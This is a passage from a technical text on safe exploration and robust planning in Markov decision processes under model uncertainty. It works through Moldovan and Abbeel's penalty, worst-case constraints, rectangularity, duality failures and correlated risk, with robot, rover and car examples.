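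Requiring only that some way home exist in each model is not enough. In the earlier example, the robot doesn't know whether to take the route through U or the one through L.

The remaining option is to calculate the probability of getting home in the average model. Moldovan and Abbeel construct two models with probability 0.5 each in which repeating one action is unsafe under the belief but safe in the average model. The same problem arises if the door is the only way home. With unlimited tries, the robot gets home with probability 1 in the average model, so every trip past the door meets any safety level, even though half of these trips leave the robot stranded.

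### Why the correct constraint is hard to check

The proof of NP-hardness starts from 3SAT, a standard hard problem. The task is to decide whether the variables in a given formula can each be set to true or false so that the formula is true. The formula consists of clauses with three options each, such as "$U_1$ or $U_2$ or not $U_3$", and it is true when every clause has at least one true option.

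Moldovan and Abbeel turn the formula into a map with a home state D and another state S. To return from S to D, the robot must pass through one state for each clause, chosen from three, and it can leave each of these states only if the corresponding option is true. Each assignment of the variables is one model, and the belief gives them all equal weight. Suppose the robot goes from D to S and waits there until someone recalls it. It has a chance of getting home only if it can choose one option from each clause without any two contradicting each other, which is possible exactly when the formula can be satisfied. An efficient way to check whether the trip is safe would therefore also solve 3SAT.

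The construction depends on correlation between states. A route through "$U_1$" and later through "not $U_1$" is impossible in every model, because the variable can't be both true and false. In the average model, each step succeeds with probability 0.5, so a robot that tries each once gets through both with probability 0.25. Treating the steps as independent makes the calculation easy, but it ignores the correlation that determines whether a route exists.

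The proof as written involves very low safety levels. If the route home depends on 20 variables, the robot gets home with a probability of only about one in a million, even when the formula can be satisfied. But the problem is also hard at realistic levels. Adding a model with weight 0.9 in which every step succeeds raises the relevant level to just above 0.9 without making the question easier.

*Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games* (2022) uses a similar construction for average reward. Each clause becomes a model that lasts three steps, the policy's actions set the variables, and the reward is 1 if the clause is true. The average reward over the models is the share of clauses that the policy satisfies. Finding the best policy is NP-hard, and so is guaranteeing any fixed share above 7/8 of the best possible average. Some approximation is therefore unavoidable in general, and for a safety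 constraint it should be conservative.

### A penalty that makes the average model safe to use

Moldovan and Abbeel's solution is to keep the average model but subtract a penalty wherever the candidate models disagree. Let $V_m(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in model $m$, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward for a state and action. If the expected total reward always lies between 0 and 1, as it does when it represents the probability of getting home, their Theorem 2 states that

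$$\sum_m b(m)\,V_m(\pi)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\bar P}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\big(\bar r(S_t,A_t)+\sigma(S_t,A_t)\big)\Big],$$

$$\sigma(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\sum_m b(m)\,\min\big(0,\;P_m(s,a,s')-\bar P(s,a,s')\big).$$

The left side is the average over the belief, and the right side is the value in the average model after the penalty $\sigma$. The penalty is zero where all models agree and negative where they differ. Some later methods apply similar penalties when learned simulators disagree. If the right side meets the safety level, the left side must meet it too.

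The proof first finds a correction that makes the two sides exactly equal for a given policy:

$$\sigma^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\sum_m b(m)\,\big(P_m(s,a,s')-\bar P(s,a,s')\big)\,V_m(s',\pi),$$

where $V_m(s',\pi)$ is the value in model $m$ when starting from $s'$. This correction restores the lost correlation, because it records whether the models that make a next state more likely are also the ones in which that state is good. It is of little use for planning, since it requires the policy's value in every model, which is what the planner wanted to avoid calculating. But every $V_m$ lies between 0 and 1, so each product is at least as large as $\min(0,P_m-\bar P)$. Replacing the products with these minimums can only lower the result.

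For the door, the reward is 1 for reaching home. At each try, the average model gives probability 0.5 to getting home and 0.5 to staying outside. The working door never leaves the robot outside, and the locked door never lets it in, so each falls short of the average by 0.5 for one of the two outcomes. Weighted by the belief, the penalty per try is

$$\sigma=0.5\times(-0.5)+0.5\times(-0.5)=-0.5.$$

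In the average model, the door takes two tries to open on average, so the total penalty is −1. With unlimited tries, the uncorrected value is 1, the corrected value is 0, and the true value is 0.5. The exact correction is −0.25 per try, or −0.5 in total, which gives the true value.

The penalty is therefore twice as large as it needs to be, and this holds for any belief $w$ that the door works. The penalty per try is $-2w(1-w)$ and the expected number of tries is $1/w$, so the corrected value is $2w-1$ instead of $w$. The method thus overestimates the probability of being stranded by a factor of two. With belief 0.5 the bound is 0, which is useless, but with belief 0.99 it is 0.98, which is close enough to be practical. The approach suits robots that are fairly sure of the way back, and it will reject many trips with a substantial risk of being stranded.

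Moldovan and Abbeel apply the theorem twice, once to the exploration policy and once to the return policy. The planner first solves an ordinary MDP to find the return policy with the highest corrected value. It then solves a constrained MDP for the exploration policy, using those values to measure how safe each state is. After every step, the robot updates its belief and plans again. The optimal exploration policies were usually randomized, and following them sometimes made the robot wander without learning much, so Moldovan and Abbeel had it take the safest action the policy might choose.

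### Grid worlds and Mars

In the first experiments, a robot explores a grid of squares whose heights are independent and equally likely to be anything from 1 to 5. It can drop any distance but can climb only one level at a time, so it may enter a pit it can't leave. When it arrives at a new square, it sees the heights of the neighbouring ones. An explorer adapted from R-MAX, an algorithm that rewards visits to unfamiliar places, had no safety constraint and got stuck before it had seen the whole map. The safe explorer made a move only after it had seen enough of the map to establish that it could get back.

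One of the grids shows how the penalty makes the method cautious. An unknown square on the return path would block it at only one of five possible heights, so the move was safe with probability 0.8. The method counted the probability of failure as 0.4 instead of 0.2, the same doubling as with the door. At a required level of 1, the robot refused the move even though there was much more to discover on the other side.

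In randomly generated grids, adding the safety constraint increased the share of squares that the robot explored. A constraint can't improve the best possible result, since it only removes options. However, plain exploration algorithms don't find the best result when mistakes are permanent, because their guarantees depend on every mistake being reversible.

The larger experiment simulated a rover on a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps. Moldovan and Abbeel divided the area into 20-metre squares and let the rover descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily enter craters that it couldn't climb out of. The initial belief about the heights came from satellite measurements, and the rover refined it with its own sensors. They measured success by the reduction in entropy, meaning how much uncertainty about the terrain the rover removed.

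| Constraint | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety level 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.86 |
| Safety level 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.94 |
| Safety level 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.57 |
| None | 3,214 | 1.62 |

Without a constraint, the rover soon got stuck in a crater. The naive constraint, which calculates the probability of getting home in the average model, did just as badly at a required level of 0.98. With the corrected constraint, the rover learned more than twice as much even at 0.98, and about eleven times as much at 0.70. Level 1 was impossible because the rover could never be completely certain of the terrain. At 0.98, the corrected constraint took a little more than twice as much computing time as the naive one, which took 2.55 seconds per step.

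The door example may explain why the naive constraint failed. A slope out of a crater is either too steep to climb or not, but in the average model the rover can keep trying until it gets up. Almost any uncertain slope then counts as an exit, so a requirement of 98% excludes very little. The experiment doesn't rule out other explanations, and Moldovan and Abbeel report only one result per setting, for a single area, with no measure of variation. Entropy also measures how much the rover learned, not how often it could still have returned home. The comparison is still useful because the two constraints used the same safety level but handled the belief differently.

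*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) keeps the idea that a robot must always be able to return but avoids averaging over transitions. It criticises the earlier method for solving a large linear program at every step, which is slow even for small problems. In the 2016 method, the result of each action is known exactly, and the only uncertainty is about a safety value for each state, such as one based on the steepness of the ground. The robot visits a state only if there is high confidence that the value is above a threshold and that safe paths lead to the state and back. The guarantee holds with high probability, provided that the safety value changes smoothly from one state to the next and the robot starts in a place known to be safe. These assumptions suit a rover with a good map of its possible movements,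 but the method doesn't cover a robot whose actions have uncertain outcomes.

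## Bounds that hold for every plausible model

To check a worst-case constraint, the planner compares a policy's worst result over the plausible models with the bound. In the floor example, this gives:

| Policy | Lowest success | Highest failure | Success at least 0.90 | Failure at most 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.60 | 0.40 | No | No |
| Slow | 0.80 | 0.03 | No | Yes |
| Test-first | 0.78 | 0.03 | No | Yes |

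Fast meets both bounds on average but meets neither when they must hold for every plausible model. Slow and Test-first meet the safety bound, but no policy guarantees a 0.90 probability of success.

If the plausible set contains the true model, the bound holds for that model no matter how unlikely it seemed. For example, Test-first fails in 3% of runs on a slippery floor, whether one floor in ten is slippery or one in a million.

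A worst-case constraint also implies the expected constraint for every belief over the same models, because an average can't exceed the largest of its terms. Conversely, if the expected constraint holds for every belief, the worst-case constraint holds too, since one possible belief puts all its weight on the worst model. Two people who disagree about how likely the floor is to be slippery can therefore both accept the guarantee.

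When the set of models comes from data, the guarantee is only as reliable as the method that built the set. Grand-Clément states in an exercise that if the method produces a set containing the true model with probability 95%, the chosen policy does at least as well as its computed worst case with probability at least 95%. This holds because the policy's actual result can't be worse than its minimum over a set that contains the true model. The 95% is a probability over the datasets that might have been collected, so the guarantee doesn't require a prior over models.

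### The robust Bellman recursion

With a short list of models, the planner can check a given policy in each one. A set built from data usually contains infinitely many models, so the planner needs a recursion. Russel and colleagues give one for costs. For rewards, it is

$$V(s)\leftarrow\max_a\min_{p\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\Big\{R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V(s')\Big\}.$$

Here $\mathcal P(s,a)$ contains the plausible distributions over next states. The only change from ordinary value iteration is the minimum, which represents the choice of an imagined adversary, usually called nature. After the planner picks an action, nature picks the distribution in $\mathcal P(s,a)$ that is worst for the planner.

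For the sets that Russel and colleagues use, the minimum is easy to find by moving probability from the best next states to the worst one, up to half the radius of the set. Suppose a robot falls in 3% of recorded attempts at a manoeuvre. The earlier example with 100 observations had a radius of about 0.42, so the probability of a fall can rise by 0.21, to a worst case of 0.24.

Wongpiromsarn and Frazzoli use a similar recursion for tasks written in temporal logic. They combine the physical state with a small automaton that records progress on the task, so that completing the task becomes the same as reaching one of a set of goal states. Goal states have value 1, and every other state starts at 0. The planner repeats

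$$x(s)\leftarrow\max_a\min_i\sum_{s'}P_i(s,a,s')\,x(s'),$$

where $i$ runs over the models still possible in that state. The values rise towards the highest probability of success that any policy can guarantee. The recursion needs to know which models remain possible but not how likely they are.

### What nature may choose separately

The recursion lets nature choose again in every state, which is correct only if the plausible set allows these choices to be independent. Such a set is called rectangular because the choices can be combined freely, like the horizontal and vertical coordinates of points in a rectangle. In an s-rectangular set, nature chooses the transitions out of each state separately. In an (s,a)-rectangular set, it also chooses separately for each action.

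Many physical uncertainties are not rectangular. If one unknown number, such as the grip of a robot's tyres, affects the transitions out of every square of floor, a bad value in one square implies a bad value in the others. As a quick check, Grand-Clément suggests looking for the same unknown parameter in the transitions out of two different states. If it appears in both, the set is not s-rectangular.

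The recursion can still give a valid guarantee for such a set if the planner first enlarges it to include every combination of the separate choices. The guarantee is valid because the larger set still contains the true model, but it may be much weaker because the set also contains combinations that could never occur.

One of Grand-Clément's examples shows how much these choices matter. An agent at a junction has two actions. One leads to a good state worth 1 and the other to a bad state worth 0, and the agent then returns to the junction. There are two plausible models, which disagree about which action is the good one. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best guaranteed totals are:

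| What the agent faces | Best guaranteed total |
|---|---|
| A known model | 4.74 |
| One of two models, fixed throughout | 4.29 |
| Either model, chosen again at every visit | 2.37 |
| A separate choice for each action | 0 |

If the model is fixed, the agent can toss a coin on the first visit, see where its action leads, and pick the good action from then on, so it loses only half of the first reward on average. If nature can choose a new model at every visit without seeing the coin, the agent has nothing to learn and must toss the coin every time. If nature can choose separately for each action, it can make both actions lead to the bad state, although neither of the original models allows this.

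### Fixed and changing models

Worst-case planning can therefore still favor policies that learn, but only if the model stays fixed for long enough. If the floor could change after the test, the worst case for Test-first would be a floor that was dry during the test and then became slippery. The robot would drive fast and fail with probability 0.40, so Slow would be the only policy that met the worst-case safety bound.

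For a memoryless policy and a closed s-rectangular set, the worst case is the same whether the model is fixed or can change over time. Grand-Clément shows this by treating nature as the planner. Once the policy is fixed, nature faces an ordinary MDP whose actions are the plausible transition distributions. An ordinary MDP has an optimal policy that makes the same choice at every visit to a state, so nature gains nothing by changing the model.

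For a policy with memory, the guarantee also depends on the shape of the set. Suppose the set in the junction example also includes every mixture of the two models. In the half-and-half mixture, each action leads to the good state with probability 0.5, so the agent can't guarantee more than 2.37 even if the model never changes.

### Why general sets are hard

Without rectangularity, even finding the worst-case result of one fixed policy can be NP-hard. The proof Grand-Clément presents uses the well-known hard problem of deciding whether a round trip on a map of one-way roads can visit every place exactly once.

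The proof turns the map into a planning problem in which the agent has no choices and nature sets the probability of taking each road. The agent earns 1 whenever it is at the starting place, so nature tries to make it return as rarely as possible. Nature's choices at different places are linked because the probabilities of the roads into each place must add up to 1, as must those of the roads out of it. With $n$ places, this rule limits the average time between visits to the start to at most $n$ steps.

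Because of discounting, irregular return times give a higher total than regular ones with the same average. The lowest conceivable total is therefore $1/(1-\gamma^n)$, and nature can achieve it only if every return takes exactly $n$ steps. This is possible exactly when the map has a round trip of the required kind, so an efficient way to find the worst case would also solve the map problem.

The rule about incoming roads breaks rectangularity because the choice in one place restricts the choices elsewhere. The difficulty arises when a few equations describe an enormous set of models. It doesn't affect the floor example, where the robot needs to check only two.

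Linked choices undermine the recursion in another way. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states that share one unknown parameter. The parameter value that is worst for an agent starting in the first state is best for an agent starting in the second. If the start is random, the worst-case value is a compromise between the two, and the best policy in the second state changes from always taking one action to tossing a coin. A recursion can't account for this because it picks the action in each state regardless of where else the agent might have started.

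### Why the worst-case car was more aggressive

In Wongpiromsarn and Frazzoli's study of a car and a pedestrian, the worst-case policy accelerated sooner, although it seems natural to expect such a policy to be more cautious.

The road has nine cells, and the car starts behind the pedestrian. The car moves forward one cell with probability 0.9 if it accelerates and 0.1 if it brakes. The task has no deadline, so waiting carries no penalty as long as the car eventually reaches the end without a collision.

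Under the policy that maximises the expected probability, the car brakes until the pedestrian crosses or the car is no longer behind the pedestrian. Wongpiromsarn and Frazzoli explain that the pedestrian is certain to cross eventually in their calculation of the expected probability. This is surprising because one of the two models describes a pedestrian who never crosses.

The likely cause is the planner's approximation of the belief. The planner could use only nine beliefs, which gave the staying model a weight of 0, 0.1 and so on up to 0.8. This weight started at 0.6, although the paper calls the two models equally likely. Each step the pedestrian spent on the pavement raised it by 0.1, so it reached the maximum after two steps. From then on, the crossing model kept a weight of 0.2 however long the pedestrian stayed there. The planner was in effect using an average model, in which the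 pedestrian has a new chance of deciding to cross at every step.

A further test supports this explanation. When Wongpiromsarn and Frazzoli added a belief in which the pedestrian was certain to stay, the expected policy also accelerated once it reached that belief.

In the worst case, the pedestrian can stay on the pavement as long as that makes things harder for the car, then step out. Waiting then doesn't guarantee a clear road, and the car may still roll closer as it brakes, which probably explains why passing sooner was better. In the simulated runs shown in the paper, the expected policy braked for three steps and arrived after seven, while the worst-case policy braked for two and arrived after five.

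The best expected probability of completing the task was 0.9454, an average for one policy, and the best worst-case probability was 0.9033, a guarantee for a different policy. Because the policies differ, the gap of 0.0421 does not measure how much expected performance is lost by making a policy robust. Measuring that loss would also require the average result of the policy chosen for the worst case and the worst-case result of the policy chosen for the average. The approximation of the belief makes the comparison even less reliable, because 0.9454 applies to a pedestrian who always crosses eventually.

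### Different worst models for reward and safety

A robust constrained MDP applies the worst case to both the objective and the constraints. If $V_0$ is the total reward and $V_1$ is a second quantity that must reach at least $d$, the problem is

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{m\in\mathcal M}V_0^{m}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\min_{m\in\mathcal M}V_1^{m}(\pi)\ge d.$$

The two minima may occur in different models. Russel and colleagues point out that the reward and the constraint can't follow separate models, since every run takes place in only one. They therefore suggest choosing one of the two worst models, depending on whether the reward or the constraint has priority, and using it for both.

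The algorithm picks transitions that are bad for the main objective and measures the safety cost in the same simulated runs. This makes training simpler but weakens the safety guarantee, because a policy can stay within the budget in those runs and exceed it in another plausible model. The inventory management experiment reports only returns, so it doesn't show whether this happens. Taking the worst case separately for the main objective and the safety cost can make the predicted reward too pessimistic, but it ensures that the policy meets the constraint in every plausible model.

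The separate minima create a difficulty for the usual method of solving constrained problems, which replaces the constraint with a penalty. For a multiplier $\lambda\ge0$, the planner maximises the Lagrangian

$$\min_mV_0^m(\pi)-\lambda\Big(d-\min_mV_1^m(\pi)\Big),$$

and then raises $\lambda$ if the policy breaks the constraint or lowers it if there is room to spare. In an ordinary constrained MDP, the best choice of $\lambda$ gives the same optimal value as the original problem, provided some mild conditions hold. This property is called strong duality.

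*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* gives a small example where strong duality fails. The example can be pictured as a robot that earns 1 for each step at its workstation but must also spend time at a charger. At each step of work, the robot can stay or try to leave for the charger. An attempt succeeds with an unknown probability between 0.25 and 0.75, and the robot always returns to work after one step at the charger. The worst case for its earnings is a probability of 0.75, while the worst case for its charging time is 0.25.

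Let $x$ be the probability that the robot tries to leave at each step. With a discount factor of 0.5, the worst-case totals are

$$\text{work: }\frac{4}{2+0.75x},\qquad\text{charging: }\frac{0.5x}{2+0.25x}.$$

The paper's example requires a charging total of 1, but no policy can guarantee more than 2/9. Lowering the requirement to 0.1 makes the example valid. The robot must then try to leave with probability 0.42, which guarantees a work total of 1.727. The penalty method gives an optimal value of 1.755, which no policy of this form can reach.

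No multiplier makes the correct policy the best choice, which is a bigger problem than the difference in value. For any $\lambda$ below about 2.45, the Lagrangian is highest if the robot never leaves, which breaks the constraint. Above that value, it is highest if the robot always tries to leave, which guarantees only 1.455 for work. The method can therefore keep switching between an unsafe policy and one that is too cautious.

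The gap depends on which policies the robot may use. Suppose it tosses a weighted coin once, before it starts. With probability 0.45 it always tries to leave, and with probability 0.55 it never leaves. This guarantees exactly 0.1 for charging and 1.755 for work. The worst-case value of such a mixture is a concave function of its weights, so the usual duality argument works again if some mixture strictly satisfies the constraint. The paper mentions a proof of strong duality for a different class of policies. But the mixture's guarantee is an average over the coin toss, and the robot never charges in 55% of runs.

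### Optimising without duality

The method proposed in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* has no multiplier. At each iteration, it estimates the policy's worst-case value for the objective and for every constraint. What it does next depends on the estimates:

- If a constraint falls short by more than a tolerance, the method changes the policy to improve that constraint.
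- If the constraints hold but the objective is too far below the current target, it changes the policy to improve the objective.
- If everything is within the tolerance, it saves the policy and sets the target to that policy's objective value.

To improve a quantity, the method makes actions with a higher worst-case value more likely:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\eta\,Q(s,a)}{1-\gamma}\Big).$$

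Here $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated worst-case value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the current policy, and $\eta$ sets the size of the change. Saving policies matters because the method may alternate between satisfying and violating a constraint. An earlier algorithm did not save them, so it could not return the best acceptable policy it had found.

The paper proves that after $T$ iterations, the loss of reward and the constraint violation are each at most of order $1/\sqrt T+c$. Here $c$ is the diameter of the plausible set, the largest amount of probability that can shift between any two of its models for the same state and action. Reducing the $1/\sqrt T$ term tenfold takes 100 times as many iterations, but no amount of computation reduces $c$. The first version of the paper left out $c$, an error corrected after a public discussion of the proof.

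The permitted violation grows with the size of the set, so the guarantee is weakest when the planner knows least about the environment, which is a serious limitation for a safety constraint. For the set with a radius of 0.42, $c$ can be as large as 0.42 before it is multiplied by the constants in the proof. The paper compares its method with another that converges without this remaining error but needs a number of iterations proportional to $1/\epsilon^4$, instead of $1/\epsilon^2$, to reach accuracy $\epsilon$.

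The experiments are encouraging but limited. In a grid world, an agent could reach its target by a short path near obstacles or by a longer, safer one. Its moves always worked in training but sometimes went wrong in testing. The new method learned the longer path, while the non-robust algorithm learned the short one. In a simulation of a car on a hill, the new method broke a speed limit much less often when gravity was 20% stronger than normal. On a simulated running robot, it earned more reward than a robust penalty method while staying within the energy limit. The first two tests each changed the environment in only one way, so they don't show that the policies were safe in every plausible model.

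### The price of covering every model

A worst-case constraint needs no weights, but it depends entirely on the plausible set, and small changes to the set can have large effects. If someone adds an icy floor on which Slow and Test-first both fail in 6% of runs, none of the three policies meets the safety bound of 0.05. Removing both the icy and the slippery floor makes Fast acceptable again.

Sets built from data have the same problem, though less obviously. For the manoeuvre with an estimated 3% chance of a fall, the worst-case probability is 0.24 after 100 observations, about 0.13 after 400 and about 0.08 after 1,600. It takes about 11,000 observations of each state and action to reach 0.05. Until then, the manoeuvre violates the bound even if the estimate is exactly right.

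Rectangular sets add further caution because they allow every part of the model to be at its worst at once. Suppose a robot crosses ten sections of floor. Each normally causes a fall with probability 0.001, but the probability could be as high as 0.02. If all ten are normal, the robot falls with probability 0.01. If all ten are at their worst, it falls with probability 0.18, far above a bound of 0.05.

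Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, reply to this problem by limiting how many states can deviate from their normal parameters. With a limit of two, the robot's worst-case probability of falling is

$$1-0.98^2\times0.999^8=0.047,$$

which meets the bound. A limit of zero means trusting the estimates completely, and a limit of ten gives the rectangular set again.

To justify a limit, they assume that each state deviates independently with a known probability. If these probabilities add up to $A$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the number of deviating states is at most

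$$A+\tfrac13\log\tfrac1\delta\left(1+\sqrt{1+\frac{18A}{\log(1/\delta)}}\right).$$

If each of the ten sections has a 2% chance of deviating, $A$ is 0.2, and for $\delta=0.05$ the formula gives 2.7. So with probability at least 95%, at most two sections deviate. With 100 sections, the formula gives 6.6, so it is enough to protect against six deviating sections instead of 100.

The independence assumption is reasonable for separate faults, such as loose tiles, but not for faults with a shared cause. If rain makes the whole floor slippery, all ten sections deviate together, and the limit of two understates the risk. A planner should therefore use such a limit only with evidence that the deviations are independent. The guarantee is also partly probabilistic, because there is a chance $\delta$ that more states deviate than the limit allows.

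Whether the limit makes planning easier depends on when nature chooses. If nature picks the deviating states in advance, finding the best policy is NP-hard, even if the parameters of each state can vary only along a line. If only the rewards are uncertain, the problem becomes tractable. It is also tractable if nature can decide during the run and the planner sees each deviation after it happens. The limit then applies to the number of steps with a deviation, and the planner works backwards from the end while keeping track of how many deviations nature has left:

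$$v_t(s,k)=\max_a\min\Big\{q_t(s,k,a),\ \min_{p\in\mathcal P_s}q_t(s,k-1,a,p)\Big\}.$$

The first term is the value if nature leaves the parameters unchanged, and the second is the value if it uses one of its $k$ remaining deviations. When $k$ is zero, only the first term applies.

Mannor and colleagues tested this on a simulated shop that orders stock for 100 days. About ten customers come on a normal day, but occasionally 20 arrive at once. When the limit on busy days was close to the expected number, the policy did nearly as well as one that knew how often busy days occurred. Policies that prepared for no busy days, or for 100, did worse. The simulated busy days were independent, as the theory assumes, so the test doesn't show what happens when they come in clusters.

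A worst-case constraint may also be impossible to meet. On the slippery floor, none of the three policies succeeds with probability above 0.80. Even a robot that knew the floor was slippery couldn't reach 0.90, so more information wouldn't help.

In other cases, ignorance is the only obstacle. Moldovan and Abbeel's robot doesn't know whether its way home leads through U or L, so the best it can guarantee is a 0.5 probability of getting home, by choosing a route at random. Finding out the right route beforehand would solve the problem. For the slippery floor, someone has to lower the bound, improve the robot or stop requiring success in the worst case.

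### Average success and worst-case safety

The robot doesn't have to treat its two bounds in the same way. If $g_m(\pi)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ succeeds in model $m$, a mixed design requires

$$\sum_m b(m)\,g_m(\pi)\ge0.90\qquad\text{and}\qquad\max_{m\in\mathcal M}h_m(\pi)\le0.05.$$

| Policy | Average success | Worst-case failure | Energy cost | Meets both bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
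| Fast | 0.915 | 0.40 | 1 | No, unsafe if slippery |
| Slow | 0.800 | 0.03 | 2 | No, too little success |
| Test-first | 0.915 | 0.03 | 3 | Yes |

Test-first is now the only acceptable policy. It uses three times as much energy as Fast to provide protection on the slippery floor.

The case for this design is that late deliveries and accidents have different consequences. The owner mainly cares about the total number of deliveries, so the robot's good record on dry floors can make up for more frequent lateness on slippery ones. That record does not help a person the robot hits on a slippery floor. The argument is weaker when failure to complete the task is itself harmful, as with a robot that delivers emergency medicine. A worst-case bound on success may then be appropriate too.

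When the bound on success is a promise about performance, an average is more suitable than the optimistic reward estimate that As and colleagues use, because that estimate could count success the robot is unlikely to achieve.

For a short list of models, the mixed design is only slightly harder to compute than the expected constraint. The linear program over belief states already contains the expected counts $y(s,b,a)$. If the initial belief $b_0$ gives model $m$ a positive weight, Bayes' rule shows that the expected count in that model alone is $y(s,b,a)\,b(m)/b_0(m)$. The worst-case constraint therefore adds one linear inequality per model:

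$$\sum_{s,b,a}C(s,a)\,\frac{b(m)}{b_0(m)}\,y(s,b,a)\le d\quad\text{for every }m.$$

For Fast, the overall probability of failure is 0.049, and observing a failure raises the probability of a slippery floor from 0.1 to 0.816, a factor of 8.16. Multiplying 0.049 by this factor gives 0.40, the probability of failure on the slippery floor. The number of belief states remains the main obstacle, and the method doesn't work for sets with infinitely many models.

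The mixed design still depends on the plausible set. With the icy floor in the set, no policy that crosses the floor is safe enough, and a robot that stays on its charger has an average success of zero. The result also depends on the quality of the test. If the test mistakes a slippery floor for a dry one with probability $e$, Test-first fails on the slippery floor with probability

$$0.03(1-e)+0.40e,$$

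which stays within 0.05 only if $e$ is at most about 5.4%. The expected safety bound sets no such limit. Even if the test reported a dry floor every time, the average probability of failure would be 0.049.

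## How a satisfied average can hide a dangerous model

The plan Fast meets the expected safety bound, with an average failure probability of 0.049, but it fails in 40% of runs on a slippery floor. A plan can meet the bound and still be dangerous because good results in likely models offset harm in an unlikely one, because many robots depend on the same unknown floor, or because the belief is wrong. Several of these causes can apply at once, but each calls for a different remedy.

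### Compensation between models

The slippery floor contributes 0.04 of Fast's average of 0.049, so about 82% of the expected harm comes from a model with 10% of the belief. The dry floor contributes only 0.009, which leaves 0.041 of the permitted 0.05. Because failures on the slippery floor are weighted by 0.1, the constraint would allow a failure probability of up to 0.41 there. Making the robot perfectly safe on dry floors would raise that limit to 0.50, so improving safety in the likely model loosens the requirement in the unlikely one.

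A planner that minimises energy tends to find plans of this kind. Fast uses less energy than Test-first on every floor and causes more harm only on the slippery one. Markov's inequality limits only the total probability that such dangerous models can have under the belief.

According to *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022), training for the average case is acceptable if developers know, or can check, that good average results carry over to the real environment. The paper calls such training unacceptable in many applications where safety or regulation demands good results even in environments that count little toward the average, and where nobody can validate the policy well enough beforehand.

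### A hundred robots on one floor

Suppose a company sends out 100 robots that all use Fast. If each robot has its own floor, independently slippery with probability 0.1, the company expects 4.9 failures. If all the robots work on one floor, it also expects 4.9 failures, because the expected total doesn't depend on whether the failures are related. The spread is very different, however. For $N$ robots with average failure probability $\bar h$, the variance of the number of failures is

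$$N\bar h(1-\bar h)\quad\text{on separate floors},\qquad N\bar h(1-\bar h)+N(N-1)\,\mathrm{Var}_b(h)\quad\text{on one floor}.$$

Here $\mathrm{Var}_b(h)$ is the variance of the failure probability across models, which is $0.9\times0.1\times0.39^2=0.0137$ for Fast. The extra term counts pairs of robots because robots on the same floor tend to succeed or fail together.

| | Separate floors | One shared floor |
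|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Standard deviation | 2.2 | 11.8 |
| Chance of no failures | 0.7% | 33% |
| Chance of 20 or more failures | Less than one in ten million | 10% |

About five failures is unlikely on the shared floor, because the company expects one failure if the floor is dry and 40 if it is slippery. The chance of at most one failure is two in three, so the fleet will usually look safer than the average suggests.

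A larger fleet doesn't solve the problem. With 10,000 robots, the standard deviation of the failure rate is about 0.2 percentage points if they work on separate floors, but still 11.7 points if they share one floor, because the uncertainty about that floor doesn't average out.

### When the average is enough

The expected constraint is adequate if the concern is total harm over many independent cases and each failure does about the same damage. For example, a company that pays for minor repairs at hundreds of unrelated sites can budget for a 4.9% failure rate and will rarely be far wrong.

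An average constraint is inadequate if harm grows faster than the number of failures. A company that can repair 20 robots a day has almost no chance of exceeding that limit if the robots work on separate floors, but a 10% chance if they share one. An average constraint is also inadequate if all the accidents happen to the people in one building, since safe floors elsewhere don't compensate them.

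Irreversibility matters because it removes the chance to learn from the first accidents. If the robots cross a shared slippery floor one after another and the company stops after the second failure, it will stop after about five crossings on average and avoid most of the expected 40 failures. However, the same rule has a 26% chance of stopping the robots needlessly during 100 crossings of a dry floor. The rule doesn't help if all 100 robots start together or if a single failure is already catastrophic.

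The company could also keep the average but apply it to the whole fleet, requiring the probability of 20 or more failures to be at most 1%. Fast then passes with separate floors but fails with a shared one. This is still an expected constraint, since a probability is an average over the belief, but it now accounts for the correlation between failures. The bound still depends on the belief, though, and models with less than 1% of the weight could be arbitrarily dangerous.

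### Beliefs that are wrong or incomplete

If the slippery floor has probability $w$, Fast's average failure probability is $0.01+0.39w$. This stays within 0.05 only if $w$ is at most about 0.103. The robot's belief of 0.1 only just passes, but if 15% of floors are actually slippery, Fast fails 6.9% of the time on average. Test-first has an average failure probability of $0.01+0.02w$, which never exceeds 0.03, so an error in the weights can't make it break the bound. A planner can run this check for any policy by varying the weights.

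Leaving out the true model is a harder problem, because Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero. According to *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014), if the belief settles on one of the available models, it settles on the one closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how poorly one distribution predicts data from another. Under severe misspecification, the belief may not settle at all.

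The closest model may not be a safe substitute. Suppose Fast really fails in 10% of runs on some floor, but the robot considers only the dry model, with a 1% failure rate, and the slippery model, with 40%. If it observes only whether each run fails, each failure multiplies the odds on "slippery" by 40, and each run without a failure multiplies the odds on "dry" by 1.65. Over ten runs with one failure, the odds on "dry" rise by a factor of about 2.3. The robot becomes increasingly certain that Fast fails 1% of the time, although the true rate is ten times that and twice the bound. Its confidence in the dry model will grow in this way on any floor where the true failure rate is below about 12%.

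The 2014 paper proposes a modified Bayesian method that learns more cautiously from the data. In its experiments on linear regression, this method predicted much better than ordinary Bayesian inference when the model was wrong, and hardly worse when the model was right. In the floor example, giving each observation less weight would slow the drift towards "dry" but not reverse it. The robot needs another model, or a check of its actual failure rate against the bound.

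### Domain randomisation with a cost bound

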